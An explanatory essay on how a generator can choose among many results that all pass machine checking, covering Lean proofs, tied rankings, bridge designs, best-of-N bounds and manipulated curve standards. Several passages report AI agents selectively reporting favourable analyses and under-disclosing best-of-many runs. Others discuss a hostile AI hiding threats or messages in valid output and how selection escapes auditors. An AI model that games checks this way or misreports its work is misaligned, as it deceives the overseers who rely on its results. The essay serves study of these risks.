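# Choosing which valid result to present among many that pass machine checking

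## What a machine check certifies and what it leaves open

A machine check automatically tests whether a result meets stated requirements. Mathematicians run such checks on proofs, and engineers run them on programs and circuits. Data analysts have a looser version, in which software reruns the analysis and a reviewer looks over the method. Machine checks let readers use work from people they have no reason to trust. If software has confirmed every step of a proof, it hardly matters who wrote it or why.

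Most tasks have many acceptable answers. The valid set is all the results that the machine check would accept for a given task, and it can have millions of members. The generator is the person, organisation or AI system that produces results and chooses which one to present. The unshown results are the valid results that the generator found, or could have found, but did not present. The choice can do harm because valid results usually differ in unchecked properties, which are features that matter to someone but that the check does not test. A generator with aims of its own can choose based on those properties, and the reader then gets a correct result that also suits the generator.

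### The check as a function

A machine check V returns V(r) = 1 if a result r meets the requirements and V(r) = 0 if it does not. The valid set contains every r with V(r) = 1. If a and b are two different results in this set, V returns 1 for both. Its output shows that each is acceptable but not how they differ, so it gives no basis for choosing which one to present.

Lean is a proof assistant, a system in which people or programs write mathematical proofs that a small trusted core, the kernel, checks. Axiom's *verify_proof*, a checking service for Lean proofs, takes a formal statement and a candidate proof and reports validity in a single true-or-false field. The strictest checker for Lean, comparator, also returns accept or reject, but it takes more input. Lean's instructions call for a file with the theorem to prove, a second file with the submitted solution, and a list of the axioms the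 solution may use.

Lean's reference manual separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, and the kernel checks only the first. The manual also distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones, and classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For these it recommends a series of increasingly strict checks. The strictest, comparator, builds the submission in a sandbox, replays the proof through the kernel and confirms that the theorem proved is the one requested. According to the manual, this still relies on some assumptions, such as that the logic is sound and that the statement contains no human error. Even if all of them hold, the checks guard against a proof that is wrong, proves something else or attacks the reader's computer. A generator with a thousand correct proofs of the requested theorem can therefore present any one of them and pass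 the strictest check.

Which properties go unchecked depends on the check. For example, the axiom of choice, one of Lean's three standard axioms, allows a proof to assert that an object exists without constructing it. This matters a good deal to a reader who hoped to extract a working algorithm from the proof, but not to one who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. A reader who wants an algorithm can remove the axiom from the permitted list, and the checker will then test whether the proof uses it.

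### Ten applicants with the same score

The formal requirement for sorting is simple. The textbook chapter *Sort*, which teaches students to prove programs correct, states it in one line: for every input list, the output must be a rearrangement of the input and in order. The student then proves that a short program meets this requirement for every possible list, which is a far stronger guarantee than passing a batch of tests.

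The chapter's program sorts plain numbers, so the requirement allows only one output for each list. The sample list contains three fives, and nobody could tell if the program swapped two of them. If it sorted job applicants by score, swapping two with the same score would change the output, because each score belongs to a different person.

Suppose an employer commissions a program to rank 200 applications by score, best first, and demands a proof that the output is always a rearrangement of the input in order of score. The programmer supplies a proof, and the checker accepts it. Ten applicants then tie for the top score, and nobody else ties. The requirement puts these ten in the first ten places but leaves their order open, so 10! = 3,628,800 different rankings satisfy it. The course text *3.1 Terminology and notation* notes that the sorting problem does not specify how to order records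 with equal keys, so several solutions can be possible.

We can measure this freedom in bits of choice, the base-2 logarithm of the number of valid results the generator can choose among. Here it is log₂(3,628,800), or about 21.8 bits, roughly equivalent to 22 free yes-or-no choices.

The programmer decides which tied applicant comes first, and changing a single symbol can change the order. The program in *Sort* builds its output by inserting items one at a time, starting from the back of the list. Adapted to rank the best first, it would place each applicant in front of the first one whose score is no higher, which would keep tied applicants in their original order. If "no higher" were changed to "strictly lower", every tied group would come out reversed. Both versions meet the requirement, as does one that breaks ties by age, postcode, or whether the applicant went to the programmer's old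 university. Even an honest programmer makes this choice, probably without noticing, because tied applicants have to come out in some order.

How much the order matters depends on what the employer does next. If all ten candidates get an interview, it hardly matters. If only the first three do, the 3,628,800 orderings give just 120 possible shortlists (30,240 orderings lead to each), so the programmer's choice amounts to 6.9 bits. If the employer hires the first name, the programmer has chosen the new employee from ten candidates, which takes 3.3 bits. The number of valid results therefore sets an upper limit on the generator's influence, but the actual influence is usually well below it.

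The employer could add a tie-breaking rule. Programmers call a sort stable if tied records keep their input order, and a proof of stability would leave one valid output, a canonical answer, though whoever arranged the input would then determine the order of ties. The employer could also try to write down and check every property that matters, but *Sort* says nobody can prove that a formal requirement is the right one, because the real requirement is an informal idea in someone's head. The employer in this example did not think of ties. Many unchecked properties are also innocent. The chapter leaves running time unproved, so a slow sorting program and a fast one can satisfy the same requirement.

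### Proofs, designs and data analyses

The same structure appears in proofs, designs and data analyses. For a proof, the checker confirms that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps and that the conclusion is the requested theorem. For a design, such as a program, circuit or mechanical part, the check confirms by proof, simulation or test that the design meets each stated requirement. For a data analysis, software can confirm that the code runs on the data and yields the reported number, and a reviewer then judges whether the method is defensible.

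That last judgement is a much weaker check than a proof checker. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) gives figures on how much weaker. AI agents produced 160 analyses of disputed questions, such as whether immigration lowers support for the welfare state. An AI reviewer then checked each analysis for any methodological error serious enough that a reader should not trust the estimate, and passed 137 (86%). For 40 of the analyses, three people with PhD-level statistical training made the same check, and a majority of them passed 31.

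But the reviewers often disagreed about which ones. Average agreement between pairs of human reviewers was 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The AI reviewer matched the human majority on 28 of the 40. So the line between valid and invalid analyses is unclear and depends partly on who is reviewing, whereas for proofs it is clear, at least as long as the kernel has no bugs.

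Better reviewers would separate sound analyses from unsound ones more accurately, but they would not solve the problem of choosing among the sound ones. The reviewers in this study saw a structured summary of each analysis, including the outcome, sample restrictions, control variables and model, with about as much detail as a published paper would give. They could judge whether the analysis was sound, but as Miao and colleagues point out, reviewers often cannot tell from this kind of review whether the analyst picked it from many alternatives because it supported a preferred conclusion.

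### Exploration, selection, error and fabrication

A generator shapes what the reader sees through exploration, in which it chooses which candidates to produce, and then through selection, in which it chooses which of its valid candidates to present.

Exploration and selection are hard to separate in human research because usually only the final analysis survives, but AI agents leave logs. Miao and colleagues gave each agent a short statement of prior belief, for instance that immigration erodes support for welfare or that it does not, and told none of them to reach a particular result. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, saw the results as it went, and then reported one of the hundred. Agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round, but the gap between them widened in later rounds as they explored. Selection added to this gap, since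 the models the agents reported leaned further towards their assigned beliefs than the average model of the last round did.

In one pair of log entries, two agents ran essentially the same simple regression and got the same small negative estimate. The agent with the anti-immigration belief took it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The agent with the pro-immigration belief attributed it to differences between countries and planned new models to adjust for them. A competent statistician could defend either reading. But they lead to different candidate models, and even a complete record of what an agent tried will not include the models it never thought worth trying.

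*Inference after coding agents* (2026) describes an agent that ran the same regression on six survey questions about welfare. It reported the result for the question about government responsibility for the unemployed, explaining in its log that "it has the clearest negative estimate". The choice didn't require a miscalculated or invented number. It didn't require a political motive either, since the agent's prompt was pro-immigration and the estimate pointed the other way. Eleven of twenty runs with an anti-immigration prompt arrived at the same analysis. The paper's interpretation is that the newest coding agents resist steering by persona better than earlier ones did, but still try various models and favour the more significant results.

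Fabrication, which means reporting a number that no analysis produced, needs a different remedy from error. A common error in AI-written research is misattribution, where the number is real but belongs to something else. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 papers written by AI agents. Of the claims without proper support, roughly four in five used numbers that existed in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. A minority used numbers with no source at all. A test that only checks whether the value appears somewhere in the files would accept 87 to 95% of the misattributed numbers, so they built a checker that traces each number to the run it supposedly came from.

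A selected result would also pass that stricter checker, because its number is real and comes from the run the report names. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a case from Owen's *InnovationEval* (2026), in which agents did many near-identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents disclosed this in passing or not at all, though their transcripts show they were aware of it. Once Owen removed the selection that the task did not allow, little of the claimed improvement was left. Tracing each number to its source would not have revealed the selection, because the omission of the other runs misled the reader.

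### The same worry about a hostile AI

The agents in these experiments had at most a mild slant. In a LessWrong post of 20 December, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Paul Christiano (2010) considered the extreme case of a hostile superintelligence whose every message must pass an automatic filter. He noted that a valid proof of a famous conjecture could still carry a hidden threat to manipulate its reader. A commenter, jimrandomh, made the point more generally, saying that the proof checker already rules out incorrect information and the remaining danger is correct information with "all of its degrees of freedom besides correctness optimized against you". Christiano later withdrew his proposed remedy, but the problem does not depend on it.

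### Presenting nothing

Christiano's post describes the AI as a genie in a bottle and notes that the genie can always stay silent. A generator with n valid results therefore has n + 1 options, because it can also present none of them. With the ten tied applicants, the extra option is negligible because there are already 3,628,800 possible orderings. When there is only one valid result, being able to withhold it gives the generator one bit of freedom instead of none.

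When no result arrives, a machine check is of little use because it has nothing to examine. The reader cannot tell whether no result exists, whether the generator looked and failed, or whether it found one and withheld it. For many problems, even an honest generator could not settle the question. A commenter under Christiano's post gave the example of satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. A generator can prove that such values exist by showing them, but there is no known comparable way to prove in general that none exist.

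The generator can also choose when to present a true result. Christiano's post removes this choice by having the filter accept messages only during a fixed period, such as ten minutes, and report the outcome exactly when that period ends, whatever the generator does. Few real arrangements are that strict. A company with a sound but unwelcome safety analysis can usually publish it the week after the regulator has decided, and the analysis will pass every check it would have passed the week before.

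## How much influence the choice gives

Suppose a city wants a footbridge, and software checks each proposed design against the required strength, width and budget. A contractor uses a program to generate 1,000 valid designs at random, then shows the city one. The designs differ in ways the software doesn't check, such as how much the contractor will earn from maintaining the bridge.

How much the contractor gains by choosing depends on what it wants. Four measures are useful: the number of bits of choice, the chance of finding a design with a rare property, how much the choice can change a quantity such as maintenance income, and how much the designs it presents differ from typical valid ones.

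### Bits of choice

With N designs to choose from, the contractor has log₂ N bits of choice, or about 10 bits for 1,000 designs. Each doubling adds one bit, so a million designs give about 20.

Suppose a contractor can choose among about 1,000 valid designs, which gives about ten bits of choice. If half of the designs have stairs on the north bank, requiring those stairs uses one bit and leaves about 500 designs. Requiring a second feature that is just as common, and unrelated to the stairs, leaves about 250. After ten such requirements, only about one design is left, so the contractor can't choose any further. Rarer features use more bits. A feature that appears in a share ε of valid designs uses log₂(1/ε) bits, so a one-in-eight feature uses three.

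The bits can also carry a message. If the contractor and an accomplice had numbered the 1,000 designs in advance, the contractor could send two letters of the alphabet just by choosing which bridge to propose.

### The chance of finding a rare property

Now suppose the contractor wants a design with a joint that only its own engineers can repair. Let ε be the share of valid designs with such a joint. A random design lacks it with probability 1 − ε, and N independent designs all lack it with probability (1 − ε)^N. The chance that at least one has it is therefore

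1 − (1 − ε)^N.

If ε = 0.001 and N = 1,000, the probability of at least one such joint is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63%. Batches of 1,000 designs contain one such joint on average, but some contain two or three, and 37% contain none.

For small ε, the formula is close to 1 − e^(−Nε), so the result depends almost entirely on the product Nε. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) gives the same form for the chance that at least one of many AI-written answers is correct. With 1,000 designs, the contractor will almost certainly find a property that one design in a hundred has, but has only about a 10% chance of finding one that occurs in one design in ten thousand.

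If T is the expected number of tries, then T = 1 + (1 − ε)T, because the contractor always makes a first try and, with probability 1 − ε, fails and has to start again. This gives T = 1/ε. A one-in-a-thousand joint takes 1,000 tries on average, though the contractor would need about 3,000 to be 95% sure of getting one.

How serious an obstacle this is depends on how long each try takes. A program that makes a valid design every millisecond will find one with a one-in-a-million property in about 17 minutes on average. For this reason, cryptographers worry that the designer of a standard elliptic curve could try random seeds until one gave a curve with a secret weakness. The same formula explains why researchers who try many analyses report more false positives.

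The formula assumes independent tries. If the 1,000 designs are small variations on one bridge, they will mostly share the same joints, and the contractor's real chance may be closer to that of someone with 20 independent designs.

### How far picking the best moves a number

Often the contractor wants to maximize a single quantity, such as maintenance income. Suppose this income averages £2 million across valid designs, with a standard deviation of £100,000. The contractor picks whichever of its N designs has the highest income, a method people in AI call best-of-N selection.

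The average gain has a simple limit if income is sub-Gaussian, which means roughly that extreme values are no more common than under a normal distribution. The exact condition is that E[e^(λZ)] ≤ e^(λ²σ²/2) for every number λ, where Z is a design's income minus the mean and E means the average. A normal distribution meets this condition with σ equal to its standard deviation, and any quantity with fixed upper and lower limits meets it for some σ.

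Jiao, Han and Weissman (2016), in *Dependence Measures Bounding the Exploration Bias for General Measurements*, set out the standard proof. Let M be the largest of Z₁, …, Z_N. For any λ above zero,

e^(λE[M]) ≤ E[e^(λM)] ≤ E[e^(λZ₁)] + … + E[e^(λZ_N)] ≤ N e^(λ²σ²/2).

The first step holds because the exponential curve bends upwards. The second holds because the largest of N positive numbers can't exceed their sum, and the third is the sub-Gaussian condition. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives

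E[M] ≤ (ln N)/λ + λσ²/2.

This is true for every positive λ, so we can use the λ that makes the right-hand side smallest, which is √(2 ln N)/σ. The result is

E[M] ≤ σ√(2 ln N).

With N = 1,000 the limit is 3.7σ, so the contractor can expect at most about £370,000 above the average. If income is exactly normal, the expected gain is about 3.24σ, or £324,000. The proof does not require independence, so the limit also holds for designs that resemble each other, although choosing among near-copies usually gains much less.

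The gain grows very slowly with N. Going from 1,000 designs to a million doubles ln N, which raises the limit by a factor of √2, from 3.7σ to 5.3σ. So a thousand times as much work earns the contractor roughly another £150,000, and going from 1,000 to 2,000 adds only about £18,000. Early tries add the most. If incomes are normally distributed, the best of just ten designs beats the average by 1.54σ, nearly half of what the best of 1,000 achieves. A rule that limits a generator to ten attempts therefore still leaves it considerable influence over any property that varies widely.

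### How far the shown results drift from typical ones

If a contractor builds bridges in many cities, somebody might compare the designs it shows with typical valid designs. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P(r) is the probability that the contractor shows design r, and Q(r) is the probability that a random valid design is r, the divergence is the average of ln(P(r)/Q(r)) over the designs the contractor shows. It is zero when P and Q are the same. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

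The influence of best-of-N selection can be calculated using each design's income percentile u, a number from 0 to 1. A random design is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The best of N has a percentile below u only if all N do, which has probability u^N, so the density of its percentile is N u^(N−1). *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) points out that at N = 64, about half the picks already come from the top 1%. At N = 1,000, half come from the top 0.07%.

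The density of a random design is 1, so the divergence is the average of ln(N u^(N−1)), which equals ln N plus (N − 1) times the average of ln u. For the best of N, the average of ln u is −1/N. The divergence is therefore

ln N − (N − 1)/N.

For N = 1,000 this gives 5.9 nats, or 8.5 bits. For someone who knew both P and Q, seeing a single design would typically multiply the odds that the contractor had picked the best of 1,000, rather than one at random, by a factor in the hundreds.

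AI researchers use this formula when a language model writes n answers and a scoring program, called a reward model, chooses one. Many papers treated it as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that it is only an upper limit. Their counterexample has two equally likely outcomes. Choosing the preferred one from 1,000 tries raises its probability from one half to almost 1. Its probability cannot more than double, so the divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n gets.

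The formula is nearly exact when repeats are unlikely. Beirami and colleagues prove that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ if no outcome has probability above δ. For 1,000 bridge designs, each with at most a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing, the error is at most 0.002 nats. They also show that a best-of-n result beats a fresh random one with probability at most n/(n + 1), which is 99.9% for n = 1,000.

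| Valid results (N) | Bits of choice | Chance of a one-in-a-thousand property | Limit on average gain | Limit on divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 1% | 2.1σ | 1.4 nats |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 63% | 3.7σ | 5.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | over 99.9% | 5.3σ | 12.8 nats |

Divergence also limits the gain directly. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that a selection rule with divergence D can shift the average of a sub-Gaussian property by at most σ√(2D). For the best of 1,000, this bound is 3.44σ, which is tighter than 3.7σ and closer to the true value of 3.24σ for a normal distribution. The bound applies to any selection rule, so a generator whose results must look typical can achieve only a smaller gain.

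A generator can make its choices look more typical by using soft best-of-N, which picks at random but gives higher-scoring results better odds. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives an upper limit on how far this method can diverge from purely random choice. In a small numerical test, the limit was exact when the generator picked purely at random or always took the top result, and too high in between. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) tightens limits of this kind by accounting for how common high-scoring results are before selection.

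### Bias and the information behind the choice

So far the generator has always chosen by the property it is optimizing, but real choices are often less direct. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) covers these cases by measuring how strongly the choice depends on the results.

In their setting, an analyst computes N estimates from one dataset and reports one of them. Estimate i has the value φ_i in this dataset and a true value μ_i, the average it would have over many fresh datasets. If T is the number of the reported estimate, the selection bias is the average of φ_T − μ_T. For sub-Gaussian estimates, Russo and Zou prove that the size of this bias is at most

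σ√(2I),

where I is the mutual information between the choice and the estimates. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing all the estimates reduces one's uncertainty about which one the analyst will report.

Jiao and colleagues give a short proof. Learning that the analyst picked estimate i changes what we should expect its value to be. By a standard inequality, λ times that change is at most λ²σ²/2 + D_i, where D_i is the divergence between the distribution of the estimates given that pick and their overall distribution. The average of D_i over all picks is I, so the bias is at most I/λ + λσ²/2. This is the earlier expression for the best of N, with I in place of ln N. Minimizing over λ gives σ√(2I).

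Now suppose there are N independent estimates with the same distribution, and the analyst always reports the largest. Before anyone sees the data, each estimate is equally likely to be the largest, so the uncertainty about the choice is ln N. Once we know the estimates, no uncertainty remains. So I = ln N, and the bound becomes σ√(2 ln N), the same limit as before.

The bias is smaller when the choice depends less on the estimates. If the analyst picks at random from the ten largest of 1,000 estimates, I falls to ln 100 and the limit on the bias falls from 3.7σ to 3.0σ. Both I and the bias are zero if the analyst fixes the choice in advance, or chooses with one half of the data and estimates with the other.

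The choice can even depend heavily on the data without causing bias, as long as it depends only on features that are independent of the reported value. Russo and Zou give the example of a biologist who picks the marker with the highest sample variance and reports its mean. For normal data, sample means and sample variances are independent, so choosing by variance doesn't bias the reported mean.

A strong real effect also reduces the bias. Russo and Zou simulated 1,000 estimates of which only one had a true value above zero, and always reported the largest. As they raised that true value from 1 to 4 standard deviations, that estimate was the largest more often, so the choice depended less on noise and the bias shrank.

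Random selection also helps. In another simulation, the procedure had to report 100 effects from a pool of 1,000 real and 100,000 null ones. Picking at random, with better odds for larger estimates, gave much less bias than taking the top 100. It was just as accurate at finding real effects when they were strong, but missed more of them when they were moderate. More data helps too. When each estimate is an average of n independent observations, σ is proportional to 1/√n, so four times as much data halves the limit.

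This protection has a large gap, though, because the theorem compares each estimate only with its own true value. Suppose a company can study a drug's effect on blood pressure or on survival, and knows from earlier work that the drug lowers blood pressure but doesn't extend life. It chooses blood pressure before collecting any data. The mutual information is zero and the estimate is unbiased, yet the company has still picked the question that makes its drug look better. Independently replicating the blood pressure study wouldn't expose this, because it would give the same answer.

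### Choosing with an unreliable score

The contractor can probably predict maintenance income fairly well, but it would find it much harder to predict which design the city's planners will like best. If it can only guess, the highest-scoring design will score highest partly because the contractor overestimated it, and having more candidates may not help.

Gui and colleagues analyze the case where the score equals the true value plus an independent error and the true value has fixed limits. With normal errors, adding candidates keeps improving the generator's pick. With somewhat heavier errors, from a Laplace distribution, the improvement levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, where huge errors are not that rare, the top score eventually carries almost no information about the true value, and the pick is no better than a random one. If the errors are normal but vary most for bad candidates,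 a large enough search does worse than picking at random.

The paper tests this on AI-written answers whose correctness a program could verify. In public data with 32 answers per question, across 65 combinations of task and reward model, picking by score rarely backfired, and every failure was in code generation. A second test used 256 newly generated answers to each of 500 maths problems. When one reward model was given the answers without the questions, accuracy was highest with four candidates and about six percentage points lower with 256. Such errors do happen, but on this evidence they are not a reliable defence against a generator that chooses for its own ends.

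Yano and colleagues look at the same problem as a contest between two groups. Suppose designs that planners will like score 1.5 points higher on average than the rest, with a standard deviation of 1, while the rest have a standard deviation of 1.5. With a few candidates the higher average wins. With many, the highest score tends to come from whichever group is more spread out, even though its average is lower. Their formula puts the crossover at roughly

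exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)),

which here is e^4.5, or about 90 candidates. Beyond that point further search starts to hurt the contractor. Even in the favourable cases, where the better group also has the wider spread, the chance of a wrong pick falls only as a power of n under normal scores. With a perfect score it would fall exponentially.

Tests with few candidates can miss this influence entirely. Gui and colleagues prove that if two scoring methods differ only in the top fraction δ of scores, their average results when choosing among N candidates differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N of the possible range. With δ = 0.0001, this limit is about 1% of the range for 100 candidates but nearly the whole range for 100,000. An auditor who watches a generator choose among 100 results therefore can't safely assume that it would behave the same way with 100,000.

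### Heavy tails

The slow growth of √(2 ln N) depends on extreme values being rare, which might not be true of maintenance income. A few designs could need a new deck every five years and bring in many times the average income.

Jiao and colleagues show that if we know only the standard deviation σ, the gain from choosing can be as large as σ√(N − 1). For 1,000 designs the limit is then about 32σ instead of 3.7σ, and for a million it is 1,000σ. They also construct heavy-tailed distributions for which the best result grows almost this fast. For a property with such a distribution, a thousandfold increase in attempts could increase the gain close to thirtyfold.

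Milder cases lie in between. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers values whose chance of exceeding t falls roughly as e^(−t^θ), where a smaller θ means heavier tails. The best of N values then grows like (ln N)^(1/θ). Going from 1,000 results to a million multiplies the best value by about 1.4 when θ = 2, as with a normal distribution, by 2 when θ = 1 and by 4 when θ = 1/2.

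Heavy tails also break the bound based on mutual information. Zhang and colleagues describe a selector that usually picks at random but takes the largest value with probability c/ln N, where c is a constant. As N grows, the mutual information stays bounded, but for θ below 1 the average selected value grows without limit. With θ = 1/2, c = 1 and N = 1,000, the selector takes the largest value about one time in seven, and the mutual information is only about 0.6 nats. If σ√(2I) applied, the average shift would be at most 1.1 standard deviations, but it is about 1.8. A generator that usually picks at random can therefore shift the average more than its low mutual information with the results suggests.

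A low divergence does not guarantee a small gain either. Zhang and colleagues restate a known result that, for any heavy-tailed distribution, another distribution can be arbitrarily close to it in Kullback–Leibler divergence and still have an arbitrarily large mean. Plain best-of-N selection is less extreme, because its gain grows no faster than (ln N)^(1/θ) for tails of the form above. They also note that common reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so the normal-style formulas may often be adequate for AI answers. Money, casualties and legal liability seem less likely to be light-tailed.

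### Stakes, and results built to order

None of the four measures shows whether the choice matters to anyone. A mathematician with 1,000 proofs of a theorem has about 10 bits of choice, but the choice doesn't matter to a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. A company with two sound safety analyses of a drug has only one bit, but if regulators would approve the drug after reading one analysis and not the other, that choice determines whether patients get it. To judge influence, we need to know how much the valid results differ in their consequences, which N doesn't measure.

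The other big omission is deliberate construction. The chance of finding a rare property, the √(2 ln N) rule and the divergence formula all describe a generator that samples at random and then picks. An engineer who wants a joint that only the contractor can repair can start with the joint and design a valid bridge around it, rather than generate 1,000 bridges and look for one that has it. Likewise, the programmer with the ten tied applicants can write a tie-breaking rule instead of trying random orders.

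The number of results a generator like this produced has almost no effect on its influence. The limits are the whole valid set and the generator's skill at searching it. The contractor still can't earn more than the most profitable valid design allows, but random sampling might produce that design only once in a trillion tries.

Many generators fall between blind sampling and deliberate construction. The AI agents that Miao and colleagues studied, for example, learned from each round of models before choosing the next. Treating an agent's hundred models as a hundred random draws could badly underestimate how far the agent could move the answer.

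## Proofs, programs and designs that all pass

Someone who picks one of a thousand valid proofs of a theorem has almost no influence over later mathematics, which relies only on the theorem being true. But users of an encryption standard rely on the particular standard chosen, so whoever picks it from a thousand valid ones might be able to read their messages.

### Proofs of a fixed theorem

In Lean, a proposition is a statement that can have a proof, and all propositions belong to a category called Prop. *Propositions*, a section of the Lean Language Reference, describes a rule called proof irrelevance, under which any two proofs of the same proposition are interchangeable. If h₁ and h₂ both prove a statement, Lean's kernel treats them as the same thing, so Lean accepts h₁ = h₂ without further argument.

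Suppose a later theorem relies on the statement and cites h₁. If we replace h₁ with h₂ throughout, Lean treats the result as equal to the original, so the later theorem still checks. So no later formal result can depend on which proof the generator presented.

Lean treats all proofs of the same statement as equal, so it has to limit what programs can extract from them. If a program could extract the prime used in a proof that some prime is greater than 10, it might return 11 for one proof and 13 for another. Since a function must give equal outputs for equal inputs, 11 would have to equal 13. Lean therefore forbids programs to extract ordinary data from proofs, except in special cases where the data could not differ between proofs. It also erases proofs from compiled code, so a verified program runs the same way whichever proof came with it.

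Axioms carry over from a proof to every later theorem that cites it. If the proof h₁ uses the axiom of choice and the proof h₂ doesn't, a theorem that cites h₁ depends on that axiom too.

Not all mathematicians consider proofs of the same theorem interchangeable. In an exchange on Lean's discussion forum (Buzzard and Lutz, 2020), Kevin Buzzard asked whether Furstenberg's topological proof that there are infinitely many primes is the same as Euler's, and answered, "Some days I think it is, some days I think it isn't." Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal by definition. But a student would learn different things from these two. Euler's argument, unlike Furstenberg's, leads to the fact that the reciprocals of the primes add up to infinity, which gives some information about how common primes are.

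The generator still controls the proof's length, the route it takes, the intermediate results (lemmas) it establishes and the comments. Other mathematicians can reuse a good lemma, while a proof by brute computation may leave them nothing to reuse. The kernel ignores comments, so a comment could misdescribe the theorem without affecting the check.

### Results that people go on to use

Readers often want an object as well as a fact. The object might be a number with some property (which mathematicians call a witness), an algorithm, or a numerical limit. The generator's choice of object then affects whatever people do with it.

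Whether Lean distinguishes between two valid answers can depend on how the reader words the request. "There is a prime above 1,000" is a proposition, so Lean treats all its proofs as equal, whichever prime they use. But the reader can instead ask for a pair consisting of a number and a proof that this number is a prime above 1,000. In a forum thread with Limperg (2024), a contributor explained that two such pairs are equal if their numbers are equal, whatever the proofs. Two pairs containing 1,009 are therefore equal even if their proofs differ, but neither equals a pair containing 1,013. Lean's *Test "tutorial/105_proofIrrelevanceBad"* checks that software maintains this distinction. It tries to apply proof irrelevance to ordinary data, which the official kernel and at least eleven other checkers correctly reject.

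Suppose a bank needs a public number n that is the product of two 1,024-bit primes. Its encryption is safe only if outsiders can't factor n. A dishonest supplier could choose two primes that are very close together. The number would meet the requirement, but anyone who suspected the trick could factor it quickly by searching near its square root.

An algorithm with correct output can still do harm through its running time. Suppose a password checker must answer yes exactly when the entered password matches the stored one. One program stops at the first wrong character, and another always compares every character. Both meet the requirement, and Lean can prove that the two functions are equal, since they give the same answer for every input. But the program that stops early takes slightly longer when more of the opening characters are right. An attacker who can time it precisely enough can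 work out the password one character at a time.

A numerical limit can be correct and still be much looser than necessary. If a train stops within 800 metres, a proof that it stops within 850 is valid, and so is a proof that it stops within 1,200. A railway that spaces its trains by the proven distance will run fewer of them if it gets the 1,200-metre proof, so a consultant with a stake in a rival manufacturer might present that one.

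The bank, the password user and the railway can all protect themselves by adding a requirement once they know what to ask for. This is much harder if only the generator has the information about which property matters.

### Choosing an encryption standard

Much internet encryption uses elliptic curves. Here, a curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 3x + b, with arithmetic done modulo a large prime p. We can add two points on the curve to get a third, so we can add a point P to itself a times to get a point called aP. Computing aP is fast, but for a well-chosen curve nobody knows a feasible way to recover a from P and aP.

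Alice and Bob can use this to agree on a secret key. Alice picks a secret number a and sends aP. Bob picks a secret number b and sends bP. Each can then compute abP, but an eavesdropper who sees only aP and bP can't.

Alice and Bob must use the same curve, and they usually take it from a published standard. Bernstein, Chou and colleagues analyzed what a dishonest author of such a standard could do in *How to manipulate curve standards* (2014). They wrote the paper as mock advice to a saboteur named Jerry, who works with an eavesdropper named Eve. Jerry publishes a curve E, a point P and some supporting data S. The public uses the curve only if it passes an acceptance function A, meaning A(E, P, S) = 1. This function is like an ordinary machine check, except that it depends partly on people's sense of what looks reasonable.

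The paper assumes that Jerry and Eve know a secret attack that works on a fraction ε of the curves the public considers secure. A can't test for this weakness because the public doesn't know about the attack. Jerry therefore looks for a curve that is vulnerable to the attack and still has A(E, P, S) = 1. If a random curve passes the public security tests with probability δ, it both passes and is vulnerable with probability δε, so Jerry needs 1/(δε) tries on average.

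Bernstein and colleagues estimated δ by examining a million curves over one standard prime. The strictest version of the tests requires both the curve and its twist, a companion curve that some attacks exploit, to have a prime number of points. Only 32 of the million curves met both conditions, or about one in 31,000. If Jerry can ignore the twist, about one curve in 270 passes.

The value of ε is hypothetical. To see what might be realistic, the team looked at public attacks and how often each would work on a curve not designed to resist it. Many of these rates fell between one in 16 and one in 33 million, though one attack works on fewer than one curve in 2¹⁰⁰. Jerry could not use a secret attack that rare if he had to find weak curves by trial and error.

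Jerry's job is easiest if the public runs only the known security tests. A Chinese government office published a standard curve in 2010 and France's cybersecurity agency published one in 2011, and neither explained how it chose its curve. When no explanation is required, Jerry may not need to search at random, because he can construct weak curves and keep one that passes. The team demonstrated this using a conspicuous pattern in the digits of b as a harmless stand-in for a weakness. They counted upwards from a number with that pattern and reached a curve that passed every test after 78 minutes on a single processor core.

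### What "verifiably random" verifies

Some standards, including those of the US standards agency NIST, also require a seed. This is a string of bits that the author publishes and puts through a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking output of fixed length. In NIST's procedure the output gives a number c, and anyone can check that b²c = −27 modulo p. Nobody knows how to run a good hash function backwards, so Jerry can't start with a weak curve and work out a seed for it. SEC 2, an industry standard from 2010, called such curves "verifiably random" and claimed that the process "ensures that the parameters cannot be predetermined".

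But the check covers only the calculation from the seed to the curve, not how the author found the seed. Jerry can try billions of seeds, throw away those that lead to strong curves, and publish one that leads to a weak curve, while people assume that he drew seeds at random and stopped at the first secure curve. The same group, writing on its website as the BADA55 Research Team, points out that users verify "merely a hash computation", and that a curve would pass even if its author had used no randomness.

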